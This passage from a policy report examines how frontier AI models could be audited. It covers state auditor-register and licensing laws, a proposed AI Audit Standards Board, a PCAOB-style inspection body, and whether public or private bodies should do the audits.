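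The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for auditing a company's accounts, but there are few for auditing the safety of frontier models, so a developer and its auditor can agree on almost any method that looks serious.

California and Virginia have started with laws about the auditors themselves. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises these laws, on which the coalition advised lawmakers. California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study, in which a legislative commission will recommend how to license auditors. Legislators could consider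 a bill in early 2027.

Between them, Illinois and California have most of the parts of a working audit system. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers but won't have a register of auditors. A developer there could choose an auditor from the register California will have, and that auditor could follow the working groups' standards, but neither state requires this. California also won't require frontier developers to be audited.

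A register is useful mainly if the state can remove people from it, because an auditor can join by filling in forms, whatever the quality of its reports. A licence can require an examination or experience, but too strict a test would exclude some of the few people who can do this work. METR's staff, for instance, are skilled at testing models but are not accountants. A ban on unlicensed audits would also need to define an audit carefully, or it could cover the academics and journalists who test products without permission and have found some of the worst faults.

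### A board to keep the methods current

Registration controls who does an audit. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on how audits are done, and proposes a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would develop auditing methods and keep revising them.

They go further than most critics of standards, calling the current way of creating them "actively harmful" because different groups publish inconsistent standards that quickly go out of date, and it is unclear which to follow. They give the example of ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved to a new model and gained the ability to interpret images and then to make them. A safety audit designed for the first version would have missed most of what the product could do by the end of 2023.

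Some changes that make a model more dangerous happen outside the company. A model that writes code may pose no biological risk when it is audited but become dangerous later if someone else releases better software for designing biological molecules. In early 2023, outside programmers built AutoGPT, a program that linked several copies of a language model to carry out long plans. Nobody had tested the underlying model for this. A rule that requires audits only when the model changes would not require a new audit in either case, but a board that watches the whole field could tell auditors to add a test.

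Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to examine how a company builds its models. Somebody can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace in the finished model, just as an inspector can't judge a drug's safety by looking at the pill. Aviation authorities even ask employees how seriously their company takes safety. The process audits they propose would be much more demanding than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because they would run from data collection to monitoring after release.

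The claim that standards do harm seems overstated. Audits of online platforms began without agreed criteria, and their results were hard to compare. A board would also have to work faster than JTC 21. It could fix the broad duties by consensus and let a small full-time staff revise the tests every few months. Manheim and colleagues insist that people harmed by AI should have a say in what auditors examine, and this arrangement would at least give them a say in the broad duties.

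Good methods are of little use if auditors apply them badly. In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse, oversees both the methods and how auditors apply them. It registers accounting firms, writes auditing standards, inspects samples of finished audits, and can fine or ban firms that do poor work.

AI most obviously lacks inspections of finished audits. New York State's auditors did something similar when they re-examined bias audits that the city had already reviewed. A body like the PCAOB would inspect audits routinely, and auditors would know in advance that an expert might reread their work. For frontier AI, its inspectors would need to see unredacted reports and the auditors' notes, so they would need security almost as strict as the developers' own.

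### Public or private auditors

A government could also do the audits itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at who audits in nine other cases, ranging from passenger aircraft and medical software to company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants. They compared four kinds of auditor:

| Auditor | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | Independence, under public scrutiny | Slow to add staff or money |
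| Private firm that a public authority appoints | Has to do good work to be chosen again | Slow tendering |
| Private firm that the company chooses | Flexible, with many firms to draw on | May be lenient so that the company hires it again |
| The company's own staff | Access and knowledge of the product | Private interests |

Under both the Illinois law and the accord, developers choose the firms that audit them. Anthropic has proposed having someone else assign the evaluators, which would move frontier audits up a row in the table.

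Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where risks are severe or uncertain, where claims are expensive to verify, where information is sensitive, and where a few companies dominate. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies judge the evidence and check the auditors. Private auditors make more sense in a large market with many companies, where a government agency could not keep up.

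Frontier AI has most of the features associated with public auditing, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could handle governance audits, security audits and tests that only require querying a model. The small number of developers makes auditing easier, since auditing the six companies that signed the accord is a much smaller job than auditing every employer in New York City.

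The study describes what other industries do, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether public auditors catch more problems. They assume that a system works well when the type of auditor fits the industry's risks. Some of their measurements are also rough, such as counting Google News results to judge how much the public cares about an industry. The nine cases are better evidence that public auditing of a dangerous, secretive industry is feasible than that it is superior.

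Staffing would be the biggest obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this work. They used salaries to measure how specialised the skills are, and put a nuclear cybersecurity analyst's salary at $122,000. That is less than a third of the entry-level pay Karpf found at Anthropic. A government that paid auditors like nuclear cybersecurity analysts would struggle to hire them, and would lose many of the good ones to the companies they audit.

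A public body could manage with fewer people by doing only part of each audit. Stein and colleagues divide the work into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A specialist organisation such as METR could spend weeks at a developer collecting evidence, while a small public team decided whether the company had complied. The developer would then gain much less from choosing a friendly auditor. In Illinois, lawmakers would have to give state officials access to the unredacted evidence.
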